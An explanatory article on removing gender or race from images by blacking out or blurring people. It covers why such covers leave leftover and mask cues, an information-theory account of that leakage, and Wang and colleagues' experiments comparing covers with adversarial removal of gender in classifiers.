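# Removing Gender or Race from Images by Blacking Out or Blurring People, and the False Cues This Creates

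## How gender and race are covered up in images, and why

Computer vision systems interpret pictures. Many are classifiers, programs that take in a photograph and return a label, such as "bench" for an object or "cooking" for an action. A classifier learns from thousands of photographs that people have already labelled. It learns to treat whatever tends to appear alongside "cooking" in those photographs as evidence of cooking, including the gender or race of the cook. One response is to hide the people by blacking out or blurring part of the image before the classifier receives it.

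### A man at a stove

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, trained a model on imSitu, a collection of photographs in which annotators recorded the action and who plays each role in it. Their paper includes a photograph of a man at a stove labeled "woman", which Wired reported and the Washington Examiner's *‘Gender bias’?* repeated. The training photographs explain much of the error, since the cook was a man in only 33% of the cooking pictures. The model exaggerated this imbalance, identifying the cook as a man in just 16% of cooking pictures.

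That model had to name the cook's gender, so its mistake is easy to see. Such mistakes are usually harder to spot. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) trained classifiers to name only objects or actions, yet a second program given only their predictions could guess well above chance whether the picture showed a man or a woman. Balancing the data so that each label appeared equally often with men and with women did not eliminate the problem.

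Their explanation is that a dataset can be balanced only for features that have been labelled. A dataset might show as many men cooking as women, but have no labels for the children in the pictures. If children often appear in cooking scenes, the model can learn to treat a child as a sign of cooking. Because children appear with women more often than with men, the model then predicts "cooking" too often for women.

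The link between children and cooking is a spurious correlation, meaning a statistical link in the data between a feature and a label that does not reflect what the task is about. It becomes a shortcut once a model has learned to use it for its predictions. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision*, a survey by Dehdashtian, He and colleagues (2024), gives the example of systems that recognise the same person in different photographs. Some do very well by matching clothes, but only when the photographs come from the same day. What covering can achieve depends partly on how the attribute and the correct answer are related in the world. The survey explains that if they are independent, any correlation between them is spurious, and a model can ignore it without losing real information. If they depend on each other, a model has to trade some accuracy for fairness.

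### What the labels record

Gender and race are sensitive attributes, personal characteristics that a system's output should not depend on. The law in many countries also protects other characteristics, such as religion, disability and age, but AI research focuses mostly on gender and race, as Lee, Bang and colleagues (2023) note in *Survey of Social Bias in Vision-Language Models*.

Image datasets seldom record gender or race as the people pictured would describe it. COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs with labeled objects, has no gender labels. Zhao and colleagues labeled its images by searching each one's five captions for the words "man" and "woman", and discarded images whose captions had both. "Gender" in much of this research therefore means the word a stranger chose when describing a photograph. *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (Meister, Zhao and colleagues, 2022)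 uses the more exact phrase "binarized perceived gender expression".

Race is even harder to label reliably than gender. Some datasets use a list of groups, some of which are really ethnic or regional, and others use skin-tone scales instead. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, produced perceived gender and race labels for almost 200 million person detections in a web-scraped collection of images and text. They checked the labels against two human annotators on a sample of 648 images. On race, the annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.654, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, and the automatic labels agreed with the annotators almost as well, at 0.638. On gender, the labelling model never confused male with female in that sample. However, it sometimes used clothing to assign a gender to people who were mostly out of view,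 so hiding most of a person's body may not hide their gender.

Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025), in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, instead built a dataset whose subjects reported their own ancestry, choosing one or more world regions from a list in the paper's supplement. Self-reports are better evidence about the person than a viewer's labels, but perceived labels are a defensible standard for judging a cover, because a cover can only hide what a viewer could have perceived. In this sense, removing gender from an image means removing whatever would lead a viewer to write "man" or "woman".

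### Four ways to cover a person

Wang and colleagues tried four covers, as comparisons for a different method of their own. They dealt only with binary gender, though they remark that the work could extend to race. All four covers start from a mask, which is a map of the pixels to hide, and all four fit one formula:

$$x' = (1-M)\odot x + M\odot c$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $M$ is the mask (1 where the image is covered, 0 elsewhere), $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel, and $c$ is the fill, either plain black or a blurred copy of the same image. Methods differ in where $M$ comes from and what $c$ is.

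Blacking out faces requires a face detector, a program that locates faces in an image. Covering each detected face in black hides facial features, make-up and beards. It leaves visible the clothes, the build, the skin of the hands and arms, probably much of the hair, and the surrounding scene. Any face the detector misses also stays visible.

A box black-out uses a bounding box, the smallest upright rectangle that contains the person. Wang and colleagues used boxes drawn by annotators, which both COCO and imSitu provide. Everything inside the box turns black, which hides the whole person, including their pose, and any objects in the box. If a man is standing at a stove, the box may well cover his pan and perhaps the stove. The background outside the box stays visible, as do the box's size, proportions and position.

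The silhouette black-out is more precise. It uses segmentation, which marks the pixels that belong to a person, and paints only those pixels black. This hides skin, face and clothing fabric but leaves the surroundings intact up to the person's edge. An object in the hand may be partly blacked out, since hand and object overlap. The person's outline remains and can show a skirt, long hair or a way of standing. Wang and colleagues could use this method only on COCO, because imSitu has no segmentation outlines.

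Silhouette blur uses the same outlines but blurs what is inside them. Blurring replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, so fine details such as facial features disappear first and broad areas of colour last longest. A strong blur still leaves a red dress as a red patch of about the right shape, and skin tone can survive in the same way.

Covering a person's silhouette hides more than covering the face, and covering a box around them hides more still, but larger covers also hide more of what the classifier needs for its task. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, larger covers reduced the gender information in the output, but accuracy fell further as the covers grew. Hand-drawn boxes and outlines exist only for datasets that someone has paid to annotate, so a system working on new photographs would have to detect people automatically, and anyone it missed would stay uncovered.

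### Blindness and awareness

Covering people in images applies an older idea from fairness research, called "fairness through unawareness" or "fairness through blindness". Under the formal definition in *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (2017), a predictor satisfies this criterion if it makes no explicit use of protected attributes, also called sensitive attributes. For a bank with a table of loan applicants, this means deleting the column for race. A photograph has no such column, and the attribute is mixed in with everything else in the pixels, so covering people is the closest an image allows to deleting it.

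Deleting the gender or race column from a dataset often fails to hide that information because other data also carry it, a problem known as redundant encoding. The standard account comes from Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) in *Fairness Through Awareness*. They argue that removing the fields for sex and "interested in" from a Facebook profile would almost surely not hide that a man is gay, and cite an informal study that predicted this from the stated preferences of his male friends. Redundant encoding can do harm even when nobody knows it exists. The familiar example of redundant encoding is redlining, the refusal of financial services to whole neighbourhoods, in which address stands in for race.

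Dwork and colleagues propose the opposite course. Decide openly which people count as similar for the task at hand, then require the system to treat similar people similarly. In symbols, $d(x,y)$ is the agreed distance between two people and $M(x)$, no longer a mask here, is the system's spread of probabilities over possible outcomes for person $x$. The rule is

$$D(M(x),M(y))\le d(x,y),$$

where $D$ measures how far apart two such spreads are. Two applicants whom the agreed measure treats as nearly identical must have nearly identical chances of a loan. If race makes no difference to $d$, the system cannot bring it back through the address. The hard part is getting anyone to agree on $d$, and Dwork and colleagues admit as much.

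In computer vision, the meaning of "awareness" has shifted somewhat, and the word now mostly refers to methods that take the attribute into account during training, for instance by training a separate classifier for each group. Meister and colleagues recommend these methods, along with reporting accuracy separately for each group, after finding traces of gender throughout two standard datasets. Some methods are harder to classify because they train a model against a second model that tries to predict gender from the first one's internal data. Lee and colleagues count these as blindness because the aim is a model that contains no gender information, while Dehdashtian and colleagues distinguish them from unawareness because the training needs gender labels.

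Dehdashtian and colleagues call unawareness, which in vision takes the form of blurring faces or removing people, a naive approach that frequently does not work. Their first objection is redundant encoding again, meaning that pixels outside the cover can correlate with the attribute, as ties do with men and dresses with women. That example counts against covering only faces. Blacking out the whole silhouette hides the tie too, so the objection then has to rest on the background. Their second objection is that for tasks such as recognising what someone is doing, the person is the evidence, and hiding the person defeats the purpose.

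Covering still has an advantage that the surveys don't mention, which is that it requires only the person's location and no gender or race labels. A team that uses separate classifiers has to record somebody's guess at the race of everyone in the training set, and such guesses are open to doubt.

### The same blur for privacy

People also blur faces to protect privacy, which is easy to confuse with blurring for fairness because the images look the same. The test for privacy is whether someone could work out who is in the picture, while the test for fairness is whether the system's output changes with gender or race. In one figure, for example, Girrbach and colleagues blur the faces in their example photographs to protect the people in them, but print a gender and a race label on the box around each person. The blur protects privacy, as intended, and has no bearing on fairness.

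Wang and colleagues point out that a method that aims at fairness doesn't need to obscure the image. A classifier could be given images with clear faces and still be fair, as long as its answers don't depend on those faces. So when the makers of a large training set blur every face in it, usually for privacy, we can infer little about bias from that.

### Why a sentence is easier to edit

In text, changing one word can hide a person's gender or race. Lee and colleagues give the examples of changing "weak girl" to "weak person" and "Asian eating with chopsticks" to "person eating with chopsticks". The chopsticks still hint at race, but both results are ordinary phrases that show no sign of editing.

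Text can refer to someone as a "person" without indicating their gender or race, but images have no equivalent of that word. A photograph cannot show a human body without showing its apparent gender, age and skin tone, so an editor who wants to hide these has to destroy part of the image, and viewers can see the damage. A black rectangle looks more like the bar over a redacted name than an equivalent of the word "person".

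Lee and colleagues base their objection on this difference. They write that covered pictures are "unnatural forms of image that may result in unintended spurious correlations", and are unsuitable for some tasks that combine vision and language, such as image generation. A program that learns to draw by imitating its training pictures will presumably learn to draw black boxes if the pictures are full of them. A cover meant to break one spurious correlation could also introduce another, with the cover itself as the feature. The survey makes this objection in a single sentence, with an illustration of the covers but no experiment or citation, so the word "may" is appropriate.

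Lee and colleagues' complaint also differs from that of Dehdashtian and colleagues, who are concerned with leftover cues, the information about gender or race that remains outside the covered region, in objects, scene or colour. Lee and colleagues are worried about mask cues, which the cover itself carries through its presence, shape, size, position or texture. The two are easy to confuse. If a classifier can still predict "woman" from a photograph with a black box in it, it may be using a handbag next to the box or the size of the box. A bigger box would cover the handbag but wouldn't stop the classifier from using the box itself as a cue.

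## Theory: how a covered region can still carry information

Blacking out a person splits a photograph into the mask $M$ (the position and shape of the black area) and the remaining pixels $R$. Mask cues come from $M$ and leftover cues from $R$. Information theory, the mathematics of how much one quantity reveals about another, measures both in the same unit, so they can be added.

### Adding up the two cues

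Let $G$ be the sensitive attribute, say perceived gender. Entropy measures how uncertain an observer is about $G$ before looking at the picture:

$$H(G)=-\sum_g p(g)\log_2 p(g)$$

Here $p(g)$ is the share of people in group $g$. If half are men and half are women, the entropy is 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Write $H(G\mid X)$ for the average uncertainty that remains once the observer has seen $X$. The mutual information between $G$ and $X$ is the reduction in uncertainty:

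$$I(G;X)=H(G)-H(G\mid X)$$

It is zero when $X$ reveals nothing about $G$, and it equals $H(G)$ when $X$ settles the matter.

Suppose the observer sees the mask first and the remaining pixels afterwards. Adding and subtracting $H(G\mid M)$ gives

$$\begin{aligned}I(G;M,R)&=H(G)-H(G\mid M,R)\\&=[H(G)-H(G\mid M)]+[H(G\mid M)-H(G\mid M,R)]\\&=I(G;M)+I(G;R\mid M)\end{aligned}$$

$I(G;M)$ is the mask cue. $I(G;R\mid M)$ is the leftover cue, the information about $G$ that the surroundings add for someone who already knows the mask. Neither can be negative, so covering succeeds only if both are close to zero.

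If a black box hides a cook and men's boxes tend to be taller, that height difference counts towards $I(G;M)$, while a handbag on the next chair counts towards $I(G;R\mid M)$. Some cues need both the box and the rest of the image. A box's height in pixels means little without a door frame beside it for scale, and the door frame alone is unrelated to gender. The formula counts such combinations in the leftover cue, $I(G;R\mid M)$.

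A mask that is identical in every photograph, such as a fixed central rectangle, carries no information about gender ($I(G;M) = 0$), but it misses anyone standing to one side. Masks that follow the person have to vary, so they can carry gender information, and audits have measured how much of it real outlines and boxes contain.

Blurring adds another term because the covered region keeps some of its content. If $B$ is the blurred content, the total can reach $I(G;M)+I(G;R\mid M)+I(G;B\mid M,R)$. The last term measures what the blurred content adds, such as information from the red patch left by a red dress.

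An observer with close to zero bits of information about gender can still guess it better than chance. With equal numbers of men and women, an observer who guesses correctly 60% of the time for each has only about 0.03 bits, and one who guesses correctly 70% of the time has only about 0.12 bits.

### When the mask predicts the label

The same sum works with the task label in place of gender. A box much wider than it is tall probably surrounds someone lying down, which helps a classifier recognise "sleeping". The presence of a person can also be a cue. Xiang and colleagues hid the people in their photographs from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP then recognised indoor scenes more accurately and outdoor scenes less accurately, which suggests that it had associated people with the outdoors. A classifier trained on covered images could learn the same association from the mask,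 because the mask still shows that somebody is there.

The clearest evidence that masks can predict labels comes from research on how to check explanations of image classifiers. These explanations give every pixel a score meant to show how much it mattered to the classifier's answer. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) proposed a test called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). It replaces the highest-scoring pixels in every image with the average colour, trains a new classifier on the altered images and measures its accuracy. If the scores were right, accuracy should fall sharply.

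Retraining is needed because a classifier that has never seen damaged images can fail on them simply because they are unfamiliar. Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. A classifier trained on intact images got 0.5% of the damaged ones right. One trained on damaged images got 63.53% right, compared with 76.68% when both training and testing used intact images. Most of the drop in accuracy therefore came from unfamiliarity. The remaining tenth of the pixels held most of the information the classifier needed, so removing most of an image can still leave usable cues.

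Retraining has a cost of its own, because the new classifier can learn from the holes. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) mentions the positions of missing pixels as an additional cue. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, worked out the theory. With $x'$ for the damaged image and $C$ for its class, they write

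$$I(x';C)=I(C;x'\mid M)+I(C;M)-I(C;M\mid x')$$

The subtracted part, called the "mitigator", is the information the mask would still add for someone who already has the damaged image. If the fill value occurs nowhere else in the image, anyone can read the mask off it and the mitigator is zero. The formula then reduces to the sum derived above, with $C$ in place of $G$. Black does occur elsewhere in photographs, in shadows and dark coats, but a solid rectangle of pure black is hard to mistake for either.

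In a simple example from Rong and colleagues, a classifier has to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of an image, and a mask covers the object. After retraining, the classifier can get the answer right from the location of the mask alone.

They then trained a classifier on masks alone, with no pixel values, from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. Its accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with 85% for full images. This shows that a mask can predict a label very well, but it doesn't give an estimate of how well a person's outline would do so. The masks marked the pixels that mattered to a classifier that had already learned the ten classes, so they could easily carry class information, whereas an annotator tracing a person doesn't choose pixels that way.

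A mask with no connection to the label behaves differently. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed 90% of each image in a set of bird photographs, either as scattered pixels or as one randomly placed rectangle. Retrained classifiers scored 61.95% with the scattered pixels and 5.33% with the rectangle. This favours boxes and silhouettes, because one solid cover destroys far more content than scattered holes do. However, the rectangle was placed without regard to the bird, whereas a person's box follows the person.

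Rong and colleagues make the removed pixels harder to detect. Their version of the test, Remove and Debias (ROAD), fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little random noise, with immediate neighbours counting twice as much as diagonal ones. A small network that had identified flat-filled pixels almost without error was much less accurate on these. The new fill also made the test more consistent. Removing the most important pixels first and removing the least important first had produced unrelated rankings of explanation methods, with a correlation of −0.01. The new fill raised the correlation to 0.61.

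This fill probably would not hide a person-sized hole. Rong and colleagues tested how visible it was when the removed pixels were scattered at random, so many of them still had intact neighbours. Pixels in the middle of a removed person have no intact neighbours, so the same method would probably leave a smooth, body-shaped smear.

Researchers who test explanations still see this as a current problem. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes it as a model exploiting the spurious correlation between mask and label, which closely resembles Lee and colleagues' objection to covering people. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) avoids deletion by restoring clean pixels to a doctored image. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses ROAD because standard tests can leak information through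 the shape of the removed area.

### Can a cover introduce anything new?

A theorem seems to show that it can't. The data-processing inequality states that nothing computed from $X$ alone can contain more information about $G$ than $X$ does. If $X'$ is the covered version of photograph $X$, then

$$I(G;X')\le I(G;X)$$

A program that finds a person and paints over them uses only the photograph, which already showed the person's height and outline. On this view, covering a person cannot introduce a correlation, and at worst it fails to remove one.

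The theorem is correct, and for automatic covers it settles the question of total information. But the total is what an ideal observer could extract, and a classifier learns from limited data with limited means. Song and colleagues found a similar gap between the limit on information and the performance of retrained classifiers while studying ROAR. They smoothed the pixel scores before the test, which by the same theorem could not add information about the classifier under study. The smoothed scores still did better in 76 of 81 comparisons, apparently because they produced more solid holes.

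Since the cover can't raise the total information, "introducing a correlation" may mean making a weak cue easy to learn. Hooker and colleagues note that an input can be informative without being useful to a particular model, for example when the model is linear and the relationship is not. Body size is a good candidate for such a cue. In an ordinary photograph, a classifier has to find the person before it can estimate their size. Once the person is solid black, the average brightness of the picture tends to fall as the covered area grows, and even a simple classifier can compute an average. The link between black area and gender is new to the classifier, although an ideal observer could have worked out the person's size from the original photograph.

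Covering a person can also make a classifier rely more on the cover's shape, because it hides stronger evidence. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, point out that nothing in ordinary training stops a model from relying only on spurious cues. Before covering, the cook's hands and pan are good evidence of cooking, and the shape of the box around the cook adds little. Once the hands and pan are covered, the shape may be among the best evidence left, and training will reward the classifier for using it.

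Human annotations, such as the hand-drawn boxes and outlines that Wang and colleagues used, can break the theorem's assumption. Suppose an annotator has read the caption "a woman with long hair waits in the dark" and traces hair that is invisible in the photograph. The mask then contains information that the pixels do not. A trained detector does not add information in this way, because it works from the picture alone.

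A cover probably can't add much information this way. When Xiang and colleagues compared outlines from two annotation companies on 70 samples, the overlap score was 0.91, where 1 means identical. The differences would matter only if they were related to gender or race and came from outside the picture. Still, such differences are the only way a cover can add information in the strict sense.

Finally, the inequality compares a photograph with its own covered version, not training images with the ones a classifier is later used on. Suppose a company has person outlines only for the photographs it collected from cooking websites, so it can cover people only in those. Black shapes will then predict "cooking" during training but not elsewhere. A classifier trained on ordinary photographs can also go wrong on covered ones by treating the black patch as an object. Hooker and colleagues' 0.5% accuracy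 shows how badly a classifier can perform on images with unfamiliar damage, although losing 90% of the pixels is an extreme case.

### When the detector misses some people

Automatic covers depend on a detector, and detectors may miss some groups more often than others. Imagine a dataset in which every picture contains exactly one face, half of them from group A and half from group B. A detector finds 95% of the faces in group A and 85% of those in group B, and a program blacks out every face it finds. The probability that an uncovered face belongs to group B is

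$$\frac{0.15}{0.15+0.05}=75\%$$

Group B makes up 47% of covered faces. Whether a face is covered carries about 0.02 bits of information about the person's group, enough for an observer to guess the group correctly 55% of the time.

An uncovered face shows an observer the person's group, and it can also give a model a false cue in training. Suppose a face detector misses some faces in a dataset that was meant to contain none, and three quarters of the missed faces are from group B. A model trained on this dataset can easily use a visible face as a stand-in for B. If 60% of B's pictures and 40% of A's have the label "cooking", and the detector's errors are unrelated to the label, then 55% of pictures with a visible face show cooking, compared with 49% of pictures with a covered one. This small gap exists only because the covering was uneven.

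Real detectors do show such differences, though the size and sometimes the direction depend on the detector and the photographs. Mittal, Thakral and colleagues (2022), in *Are Face Detection Models Biased?*, found large disparities by gender and skin tone across four detectors, though these were confounded with other factors. *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* (2022) found no systematic difference between commercial and academic detectors in the size of their disparities.

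*WIDER-FAIR* (Moussi, Ronval and colleagues, 2026) is the recent work closest to the invented example. One person labelled the perceived ethnicity and sex of the faces in 16,256 images, and the researchers trained the YOLOv5 detector on them, with test images matched for difficulty. It found Black faces less often than others. A version trained without Asian faces still found 92.0% of them, compared with 89.5% of White faces and 85.7% of Black faces. Leaving Black faces out of training lowered their detection rate to 83.5%. With equal numbers of Black and White people, detection rates of 85.7% and 89.5% would mean that about 58% of the faces left uncovered were Black. The difference by sex was smaller, with 76.0% of women's faces and 73.0% of men's detected in a separate experiment.

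These rates count a face as found only if the detector's box overlaps the true one well enough, so some of the "missed" faces would be partly covered. The same caution applies more strongly to the results of Xiang and colleagues, who averaged over stricter overlap requirements. Their photographs came with self-reported skin tone and pronouns:

| Tool | What it finds | Darkest skin | Light skin (second-lightest of six) | "She" | "He" |
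|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTCNN | Faces | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| RetinaFace | Faces | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| DETR | Whole people | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Mask2Former | Person outlines | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The face detector MTCNN did clearly worse on the darkest skin, while RetinaFace's results hardly varied with skin tone. The tools that would supply body boxes and silhouettes had smaller gaps in the opposite direction. So a team that switches from covering faces to covering whole bodies may also change which group is left uncovered more often.

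Group labels do not fully explain which people a detector misses. Xiang and colleagues traced part of RetinaFace's difficulty detecting men's faces to baldness, so the faces it leaves uncovered would include a disproportionate number of bald men. For one person detector, they found no significant difference by skin tone once they looked only at pictures showing most of the body.

Uneven detection has already affected software that hides faces for privacy. *FairDeFace* (Moosavi Khorzooghi, Thota and colleagues, 2025) tested seven such methods on datasets balanced by race or gender. Two of them, CIAGAN and Fawkes, processed only 85% and 72% of the photographs, respectively, because their built-in detectors failed on the rest. Both frequently disadvantaged Asian women and Black men. These programs replace or subtly alter faces rather than black them out, but either approach requires finding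 the face first. A detector that does well in a separate test can do worse inside a finished program. MTCNN, run on its own, found nearly every face in the same datasets, yet Fawkes, which has MTCNN built in, failed on 28% of the photographs.

Detection also depends a good deal on settings. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026) reports that one detector found no face in 14.9% of images and that adding a second detector cut this to 3.4%. Another system failed on 22% of images with its default minimum distance between the eyes, and on 3.3% with a lower minimum. Most of the faces it had missed were small and came from surveillance footage.

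Reducing misses helps, but the miss rates can still differ between groups. If a second detector cut the misses in the invented example from 15% and 5% to 3% and 1%, uncovered faces would be one-fifth as common, and whether a face was covered would carry only about 0.004 bits of information about its group. An uncovered face would still belong to group B 75% of the time, because that probability depends on the ratio between the two miss rates, which would still be 3 to 1.

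## Training experiments: classifiers given images with people covered

Missed people are less of a problem when annotators have marked everyone by hand. COCO and imSitu include such markings, so experiments on them show close to the best results covering can achieve. Wang and colleagues ran the most direct comparison, testing all four covers on COCO and two of them on imSitu. Only the face black-out depended on a detector.

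### Measuring how much gender a classifier gives away

Wang and colleagues used pictures of people from two datasets, COCO and imSitu. They trained classifiers to identify every object in a COCO picture except "person", and the one action shown in an imSitu picture. COCO supplied 16,225 training images of men and 6,601 of women, and imSitu 14,199 of men and 10,102 of women. For both tasks they started with ResNet-50, a fifty-layer image network already trained to recognise objects on ImageNet. They replaced its final layer, trained the replacement, and then adjusted the whole network in much smaller steps.

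The experiments used two measures of accuracy. F1 scores yes-or-no answers by combining precision (the share of the classifier's labels that are right) with recall (the share of the true labels that it finds). Mean average precision, or mAP, needs no cut-off between yes and no. For each category, it ranks the images by the classifier's score and averages the precision down the ranking. It then averages the results over all categories. Both measures have a maximum of 100.

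The classifier doesn't output gender, so Wang and colleagues measure gender information with a second network, which they call an attacker. This four-layer network predicts "man" or "woman" from either the true labels or the classifier's outputs, without access to the image. They trained and tested attackers on equal numbers of men and women, so random guessing would be correct 50% of the time. Leakage is the percentage of the attacker's predictions that are correct.

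Let $Y_i$ be the true labels of image $i$, $\hat Y_i$ the classifier's outputs and $g_i$ the gender label. The function $r(Y_i,a)$ flips true labels at random until their F1 has dropped to $a$. With $f$ as the attacker in each case, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equal to 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise, dataset leakage and model leakage over $N$ images are

$$\lambda_D(a)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbb{1}[f(r(Y_i,a))=g_i],\qquad \lambda_M(a)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbb{1}[f(\hat Y_i)=g_i]$$

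and bias amplification is the difference when both have the same F1:

$$\Delta=\lambda_M(a)-\lambda_D(a)$$

An attacker can guess gender correctly from the true COCO labels 67.72% of the time, because some objects appear more often with men or with women. The ordinary classifier, with nobody covered in the images, makes many mistakes and has an F1 of 53.75. Randomly flipping true labels until they are equally inaccurate lowers the attacker's accuracy to 60.53%. From the classifier's own outputs, however, the attacker reaches 70.46%, which is higher than even the unaltered true labels allow. The amplification is the gap between the classifier's outputs and the equally inaccurate labels, 70.46 − 60.53 = 9.93 points.

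Wang and colleagues treat leakage as a lower bound, since a better attacker might predict gender more accurately. Model leakage was fairly stable, staying between 68.54% and 71.03% when they changed the attacker's number of layers or cut its training data to a quarter. But amplification is the difference between two lower bounds, so it could be too high or too low. The attackers also receive different kinds of input, because true labels are yes or no for each object, while the classifier's outputs are graded scores. A "handbag" score just below the cut-off may give some indication of gender that a "no" would not. Some of the 9.93 points may come from this difference in format. It matters less when comparing one cover with another, because every classifier's outputs have the same form.

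The binary gender labels are another source of error. When the gendered word in a COCO caption or in imSitu's "agent" entry is wrong, a correct prediction by the attacker is counted as a mistake.

Balancing the training data did not reduce amplification. Wang and colleagues discarded COCO images until no object appeared with one gender more than 1.08 times as often as with the other, which left 3,078 images of each gender. The true labels then revealed almost nothing about gender (53.15% leakage), but the classifier's outputs still leaked 63.22%. Amplification was 10.37 points, slightly more than before, and on imSitu it rose from 20.47 to 21.63. The smaller training sets also made both classifiers less accurate.

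### What each cover removed and what it cost

The table shows amplification (lower is better) and mAP (higher is better). The last three rows are for adversarial removal, the method Wang and colleagues proposed.

| Method | COCO amplification | COCO mAP | imSitu amplification | imSitu mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing covered | 9.93 | 58.23 | 20.47 | 41.02 |
| Face black-out | 9.29 | 55.93 | 19.78 | 38.22 |
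| Silhouette blur | 8.20 | 55.06 | – | – |
| Silhouette black-out | 5.96 | 53.78 | – | – |
| Box black-out | 5.29 | 47.42 | 10.08 | 21.76 |
| Adversarial, on the image | 8.02 | 56.14 | 15.49 | 36.90 |
| Adversarial, fourth convolutional block | 6.54 | 55.18 | 16.24 | 38.81 |
| Adversarial, last convolutional layer | 4.57 | 56.35 | 6.63 | 38.91 |

Blacking out faces removed about 6% of the amplification on COCO and 3% on imSitu. Faces are of little use for recognizing objects such as benches and handbags, and most other signs of gender stay visible. It is harder to explain why hiding faces lowered mAP by 2.30 points on COCO. Perhaps the black patches also hid ties, or phones held to the ear.

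Blurring the silhouette and blacking it out make the cleanest comparison in the study, because they cover the same outline and differ only in the fill. Blacking out reduced amplification by 3.97 points and blurring by 1.73, so a blurred figure apparently still gives the classifier a good deal of gender information. The detail left by blurring helps little with the task, since mAP was only 1.28 points higher than with blacking out.

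Covering the box instead of the silhouette reduced amplification by only 0.67 points more and lowered mAP by a further 6.36 points. The extra area often contains objects that the classifier has to identify, such as the plate in front of a diner. On imSitu, where the person provides much of the evidence for the action, mAP fell by almost half, from 41.02 to 21.76.

A classifier this badly damaged would leak less gender information whatever had damaged it. In the extreme case, its outputs would be pure noise, which contains no information about gender. The F1 adjustment only partly corrects for this. It lowers the leakage expected from the labels, but amplification, the leakage beyond that expected amount, also tends to shrink as the outputs get worse.

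Wang and colleagues compared every method with adding random noise to the original classifier's second-to-last layer. They increased the noise step by step and plotted amplification against F1. If a cover removes gender selectively, its classifier should have less amplification than a noisy classifier with the same F1. Of all the methods they tried, only adversarial removal offered a better trade-off than noise. On this evidence, blacking out people is no better than adding noise as a way to reduce amplification.

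### Removing gender inside the network

Adversarial removal sets two networks against each other during training. A critic tries to guess gender from the classifier's internal features, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. The classifier tries to name the objects while making the critic fail. If $h_i$ stands for the features of image $i$, $c$ for the critic and $p$ for the classifier, the classifier minimises

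$$L_p=\sum_i\big[L(p(X_i),Y_i)-w\,L_c(c(h_i),g_i)\big]$$

The term $L$ is the classifier's error on the objects, and $L_c$ is the critic's error on gender. Because of the minus sign, a larger critic error lowers the classifier's loss, and the weight $w$ sets how much this counts against accuracy. Wang and colleagues first trained the classifier's final layer, then the critic, so that its guesses about gender were good enough to be useful in training the classifier. They then trained with the combined objective, using equal numbers of men and women in each batch.

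The method worked best when applied at the last convolutional layer, the final stage that still keeps a coarse map of the image. It cut amplification by 54% on COCO, to 4.57, and by 68% on imSitu, to 6.63. F1 fell by 1.21 points on COCO and 2.26 on imSitu, and no object or action lost far more than the rest. Combined with balanced training data, the method lowered amplification to 2.51 on COCO and 4.64 on imSitu, but mAP dropped to 43.71 and 30.78, respectively.

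The version that works on the image is closer to covering people, since it amounts to a black-out whose shape the system learns. A U-Net, a network that takes in an image and returns a map of the same size, produces a mask, and the program multiplies the photograph by it pixel by pixel. One network predicts gender from the masked image and another identifies the objects. A penalty on changes to the image keeps the mask from hiding everything. The learned masks often hid faces or clothing and left objects visible. On COCO, this version reduced amplification by 1.91 points and mAP by 2.09 points, about the same ratio as the silhouette black-out. F1 fell by 0.93 points, compared with 5.03 for the silhouette.

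So adversarial training explains only part of the advantage, and where it is applied seems to matter more. Covering a person hides everything in that part of the image, so a pan in someone's hands disappears along with the hands. By the last convolutional layer, the network has turned pixels into features that respond to pans or to clothing, and training can weaken some of these while keeping others. It can also weaken gender cues from the background, which covering the person leaves in place.

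Adversarial removal's advantage over covering people is less complete than the table suggests. On COCO, the box black-out had slightly lower model leakage, at 64.00% against 64.92% for adversarial removal. Adversarial removal did better on amplification because its classifier stayed accurate, and the amplification measure allows more leakage for a more accurate classifier. Unlike covering, adversarial removal is also trained against a network that predicts gender, and the leakage is then measured with another network that predicts gender.

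### Leftover cue or mask cue?

With people's silhouettes blacked out, an attacker could still guess gender from the object scores 65.72% of the time. Those scores might reflect a leftover cue, such as a handbag on the next chair, or a mask cue, such as the outline of a skirt. The attacker sees only the scores, so it cannot separate the two. That would take a classifier trained on masks alone, or on pictures with somebody else's outline, and Wang and colleagues ran neither experiment. Their switch from silhouettes to boxes doesn't separate the cues either. Boxes hide the outline, and leakage fell by 1.72 points, but they also hid objects and made the classifier worse, and either effect could explain a drop of that size.

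Their experiment therefore counts against covering people, because some leakage remained and accuracy fell sharply. It offers no evidence for or against Lee and colleagues' concern that the cover itself creates a correlation.

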